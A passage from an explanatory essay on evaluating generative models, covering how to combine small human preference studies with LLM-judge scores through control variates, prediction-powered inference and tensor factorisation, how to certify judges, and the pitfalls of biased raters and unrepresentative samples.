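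A reason for discounting the metric has to explain why it favoured the baseline. If the invented team's baseline was tuned on the metric, it would probably score higher regardless of which model was better. The team could then largely ignore the metric and rely on the votes, which give 89% after the side correction. If the new model was tuned on the metric and still scored lower, the low score would be stronger evidence against it than usual.

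The timing of the reason also matters, because almost anyone can think of an explanation after seeing an unwelcome score. Nishida's explanation, that the style metric rewards strong texture, is plausible but untested. Stein and colleagues tested theirs by replacing the network. A team that can't do that can at least predict where else the metric should fail and collect votes on those cases. For example, if a metric overrates texture, it should also give higher scores to clips with artificially added texture, even when people like them less.

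A very strong preference among raters can overrule a metric even if nobody knows why the metric failed. The votes in the invented study aren't that strong. The study also doesn't report what its raters judged, where the images appeared, or why the metric might favour the baseline. The team can therefore report only that its raters and its metric disagree.

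## Combining a few human votes with many automated scores

The hypothetical team could combine its raters' votes with its automated metric instead of treating them as competing measures. It could score many outputs automatically, collect votes on a random sample of them, and use those votes to correct the average automated score.

### Correcting the metric with votes

Suppose the team's metric is an LLM judge that picks a winner for every pair of images. On the 50 prompts that people judged, it picks the new model 46% of the time. The raters gave the new model a 60% win rate, with ties split evenly, so the judge's figure is 14 points too low on these prompts. The team then generates images for 1,000 more prompts, and the judge picks the new model on 42% of them. Adding the 14 points gives a corrected win rate of 56%.

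The judge's general preference for the baseline cancels out because it lowers both the 46% and the 42%. If the team chose the 50 prompts at random, the corrected figure is an unbiased estimate of the win rate raters would give on all the prompts.

But 56% is a less precise estimate than the raters' 60%. If the judge's verdicts correlate at 0.4 with the raters' scores across prompts, the standard error of the 56% estimate is 6.8 points, compared with 4.3 for the votes alone. The judge's all-or-nothing verdicts vary a lot and match the raters' scores only loosely, so the full correction adds more noise than it removes.

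The solution is to apply only part of the correction. A *control variate* is a cheap measurement that tends to rise and fall with an expensive one. The estimate becomes

estimate = *V* − λ × (*J*₁ − *J*₂)

*V* is the raters' win rate on the prompts they judged, *J*₁ is the judge's win rate on those same prompts, and *J*₂ is its win rate on the others. Setting λ to 1 gives the 56% above, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The most precise estimate uses

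λ = *r* × (*s*ᵥ / *s*ⱼ) / (1 + *n*/*N*)

where *r* is the correlation between the raters' and the judge's scores, *s*ᵥ and *s*ⱼ are the standard deviations of those scores across prompts, *n* is the number of prompts with votes and *N* is the number without. Here λ is 0.23, so the estimate is 60 − 0.23 × 4, or 59.1%. The judge liked the new model a little more on the 50 voted prompts than elsewhere, which suggests that they happened to suit it. The correction takes off about a point for that luck.

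The variance of the estimate is the variance from votes alone multiplied by

1 − *r*² × *N* / (*n* + *N*)

In the example, the standard error falls from 4.3 points to 4.0, the same as if people had judged 59 prompts instead of 50. At three votes per prompt, using the judge saves the team 27 human votes.

The earlier calculation with Bayes' rule treated the metric as evidence about which model is better. A control variate uses the metric only to estimate the raters' preference, which it can make more precise. The method takes the raters as the standard, so the estimate stays close to 60% even though the judge favors the baseline. It therefore can't show whether the raters or the metric is right.

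### Why the savings are small

With plenty of automated scores, the share of votes saved is close to *r*²:

| Correlation between metric and votes | Votes saved |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 81% |

*The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) tested the idea on news summaries and answers to questions, using 10,000 human judgments. The metrics of the time, including BLEU and ROUGE, reduced the number of human judgments needed by only 7% to 13%. A control variate depends on how well the metric correlates with human judgments of individual outputs. On the question-answering task, that correlation was only 0.31 for ROUGE on one system's answers, although ROUGE ranked whole systems much as people did.

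Disagreement between raters limits the savings too. Chaganty and colleagues split the variance of a rating into differences between outputs and differences between people rating the same output. If γ is the second variance divided by the first, and ρₘ is the metric's correlation with the average opinion of many people, then

share of ratings saved = ρₘ² / (1 + γ)

For the overall quality of summaries, γ was 1, so even a perfect metric would have saved only half the ratings. With one vote per prompt, the largest share of votes a metric can save equals the correlation between two people's votes on the same prompt. The invented study assumes a correlation of 0.3, so a metric could save at most 30% of its votes.

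Chaganty and colleagues also report a simulation in which a perfect metric saved 58% to 86%. The top of that range is higher than their formula allows for any question they tested, probably because their perfect metric was the average of two or three people's ratings, including the rating it was supposed to predict.

Asking workers a better question can help as much as improving the automated metric. When workers corrected a summary's language instead of scoring it from 1 to 3, γ fell from 1.00 to 0.36. But corrections cost about 40 cents per summary instead of 15, and the amount of editing a text needs is not quite the same as its quality.

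### Prediction-powered inference

In 2023, Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced *prediction-powered inference*, which uses this kind of correction to compute confidence intervals and significance tests. A later version, PPI++, also chooses λ from the data. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a growing literature that uses the method to evaluate AI models.

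In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) applied it to comparisons of two translation systems. They used six WMT datasets in which people had scored every translation, so they knew what the full human study had found. They pretended to have human scores for only 20 to 200 passages and automated scores for 800 more, and repeated this 1,000 times for each setting.

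GEMBA is a metric based on a language model. Without any human scores, its 95% confidence intervals were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Combining GEMBA with human scores raised that figure to nearly 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than those from human scores alone.

The savings were again modest. On five of the datasets, the best metric would reduce the number of human scores needed by between 9% and 19%. BLEU would reduce it by about 1% in English–German. These metrics date from 2024 or earlier, so a current LLM judge might do better, but disagreement between raters would still limit the savings.

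The metric that best predicts which of two systems people prefer may not be the one that most reduces the number of human votes needed. Of 31 metrics tested on English–German translation, COMET-20 agreed best with people on which of two systems was better, but it ranked only tenth for reducing the number of votes. A team should therefore choose the metric whose score differences correlate most strongly with human preferences on individual prompts, which it can estimate from its own votes.

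Small studies need care because they estimate λ from the same few votes they want to correct. Gao and colleagues found that the usual test, which assumes a normal distribution, could give too many false positives when there were few human scores. A *permutation test*, which compares the result with those produced by randomly reversing the signs of the differences, was more reliable. They also found that judging both systems on the same inputs, as pairwise studies already do, was nearly always more efficient.

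The hypothetical team would find it easier to collect 27 more votes than to generate 1,000 more pairs of images and learn a new method. The method makes more sense when each vote takes an expert an hour.

### Learning people's taste from automated judges

An overall win rate doesn't show which prompts a model handles badly, and a small study has too few votes to measure its quality on each prompt. *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with *tensor factorisation*. The tensor is a three-way table in which each cell holds one model's quality on one prompt, as judged by one rater. Each automated judge is a separate rater, while all the people together count as a single rater whose cells are mostly empty.

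The method assumes that a small number of hidden factors, roughly like skills, can explain the whole table:

quality(*m*, *p*, *r*) = Σₗ Θ(*m*, *l*) × *A*(*p*, *l*) × Γ(*r*, *l*)

Θ is how good model *m* is at skill *l*, *A* is how much prompt *p* calls for that skill, and Γ is how much rater *r* cares about it. A pairwise vote depends on the difference between the two models' qualities, with thresholds that allow for ties.

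The researchers first estimate the models' skills and the prompts' demands from the plentiful automated scores. They then hold those estimates fixed and use the human votes only to estimate the thresholds and how much people care about each skill. With five skills, the votes only have to determine five weights and a few thresholds, so a small number of votes can be enough.

They tested the method on Gecko, a collection of generated images, and on two collections of text, BigGen Bench and LMArena. With as little as 10% of the human labels, it recovered the ranking of models within categories of prompts. It also predicted the average scores of models for which it had no human labels. Its predictions of preferences on individual prompts were as good as or better than those of strong alternatives, even when each automated judge was weak.

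These gains require a stronger assumption. A control variate stays unbiased however poor the metric is, but tensor factorisation can only use factors that influence the automated scores. If people dislike hands with seven fingers but such errors don't affect any of the automated scores, no factor will represent them, and reweighting the other factors can't make up for it. Maia Polo and colleagues offer a third stage that adjusts all the factors to the human votes. This improves predictions when prompts have several votes each, but it invalidates the method's standard confidence intervals. The method also needs scores for many models and prompts, so it suits a leaderboard better than a comparison of two models.

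### Certifying an LLM judge

Researchers also use small human studies to show that an LLM judge is good enough to replace human raters. They usually report how often the judge matches the majority of raters, but it is hard to know how high that figure should be, since individual raters don't always match the majority either. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that when raters disagree, comparing judges with a pooled human label often makes the judges appear to equal or surpass people. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, point out that an item may have several reasonable ratings, which a single "correct" label hides.

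Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, instead ask whether the judge is as good as one more person. Their test works as follows:

1. At least three people and the judge label the same 50 to 100 items.
2. The researchers set one person aside. For each item, they check whether the judge or that person comes closer to the remaining people.
3. They test whether the judge does at least as well as that person, minus a small margin that allows for the judge being cheaper.
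4. They repeat this for every person, with a correction for multiple tests. The judge passes if it wins against more than half of them.

With three people, the judge has to win against two. In a typical application, the 2026 paper *Don't "Well, Actually" Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* had three graduate students score answers to 74 questions of one type and 72 of another. The judge won against all three students on both sets.

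Calderon and colleagues tested six language models with four prompting methods on ten datasets. At least one combination passed on nine of the datasets. This is encouraging, but because they tried up to 24 combinations per dataset, the result doesn't show how often a judge chosen in advance would pass.

### How many labels a certificate needs

The test requires the same people to label every item, which many studies can't arrange. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 of its 20 datasets didn't meet this requirement. Its version of the test repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each. It then replaces one of the three with the judge's label and uses Krippendorff's alpha to measure how much agreement changes. The judge passes if the data rule out a loss of agreement larger than a tenth of the existing disagreement. For example, if alpha is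 0.27, the disagreement is 0.73, so the judge may lower alpha to no less than about 0.20.

In simulations, the researchers knew whether the judge was truly more accurate than the people, so they could count wrong decisions:

| Items | More accurate judges that failed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 12% |
| 150 | 6% |
| 200 | 2% |

Fewer than 5% of the less accurate judges passed at any of these sizes, so the main risk of using too few items is that the test rejects good judges. The results hardly changed when the labels were spread over many people who each labelled only a few items. However, the simulated items had four possible labels. Questions with only two need more items, so a pairwise study without ties would probably need more than the table lists.

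On the real datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 cases with the default prompt and in 95 with the best prompt for each judge. Results depended heavily on the task, with every judge passing on one dataset and none passing on four others. On one collection of photographs with known correct labels, eight of the nine combinations of judge and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

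A pass means little when people hardly agree with each other. In the simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fell below that level, including one of images at 0.12 and one of videos at 0.04. In small preference studies of generative models, raters may often disagree too much for the test to provide a useful certificate.

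Many studies check their automated judge with much less evidence. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 studies. They used a median of three experts to check the judge, and 13 of them used none.

Outside medicine, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) built *DeepSurvey-Bench*, a benchmark that scores machine-written surveys of scientific literature by averaging the verdicts of three LLM judges. They checked the judges against three human evaluators on 40 items and concluded that the scores align closely with human assessments. Forty items is fewer than the 50 to 100 that Calderon and colleagues recommend. Even if a judge's correlation with people were 0.8 on 40 items, the 95% interval would run from about 0.65 to 0.89. That would show that the judge does better than chance, but not that it can separate two surveys of similar quality.

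### Biased votes

All these methods treat the human votes as the truth. If the invented team's raters chose saturated images when asked about realism, a control variate would estimate their preference for saturation more precisely, and a certified judge would share that preference.

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, shows how much an automated judge's measured agreement with humans depends on who the raters are. Three experts and five crowd workers scored the same 1,600 summaries. The same judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' scores but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd's. The crowd's average scores were reliable, so random noise doesn't explain the difference. The experts' scores predicted the crowd's no better than the judge's did. A team that hired only one panel would have had no sign that the other disagreed.

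### An unrepresentative sample

The prompts people vote on also have to be a random sample of the prompts the claim covers. Suppose half of all prompts are simple and half are complex, and raters prefer the new model 70% of the time on simple prompts and 50% on complex ones, so the true win rate is 60%. If people vote only on simple prompts, and the judge scores the new model the same on both kinds, the corrected estimate will be 70%, however many complex prompts the judge scores.

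The same thing happens when researchers check a judge in one language and use it in others. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes papers that do this, including one that used a judge in 18 languages and assumed its preferences were correct. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) used LLM judges to mark answers to riddles from many cultures, and their agreement with people ranged from a kappa of 0.65 for Swahili to 0.98 for Belarusian and Catalan.

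Even a random sample can mislead if the important cases are rare. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether language models could find flawed items in BLiMP, a grammar test. The models matched the human majority on 94% to 95% of items, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But only 5.5% of the items were flawed, so approving every item would have matched the majority just as well. The models found 9% to 20% of the flawed items, while a single person found 47%.

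### Judges that score stronger models

A certificate also goes out of date as models improve. DeepSurvey-Bench tested its scoring on surveys written with Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which are far weaker than the models people now want to rank. A judge that can detect the obvious mistakes in those surveys may miss subtler ones made by newer models.

The judges in *CulturalRiddles* agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but they were too lenient towards the strongest models. Both judges accepted 9.0% of the answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected, and 6.9% of those by GPT-5.5. The judges also shared about two-thirds of their errors, so a second judge would have caught only some of them.

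Correcting for a judge's known error rate doesn't help if the rate comes from other models. Suppose that an old and a new model both answer 70% of questions correctly. The judge accepts 90% of correct answers from either model, but it accepts 10% of the old model's wrong answers and 30% of the new model's. It will then accept 66% of the old model's answers and 72% of the new model's. If the team corrects both figures with an average false-acceptance rate of 20%, it gets

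(66 − 20) / (90 − 20) = 66% for the old model

(72 − 20) / (90 − 20) = 74% for the new model

The correction has widened a false gap from 6 points to more than 8, and scoring more answers would only make the team more confident in that false gap.

A control variate avoids this problem if the votes are for the models under comparison, because the team then measures the judge's error on those models' outputs. With a certificate, the team has to assume that the error hasn't changed since the last check. A fresh random sample of votes for each new model would test that assumption, and the team could use the same votes to correct the judge's scores.
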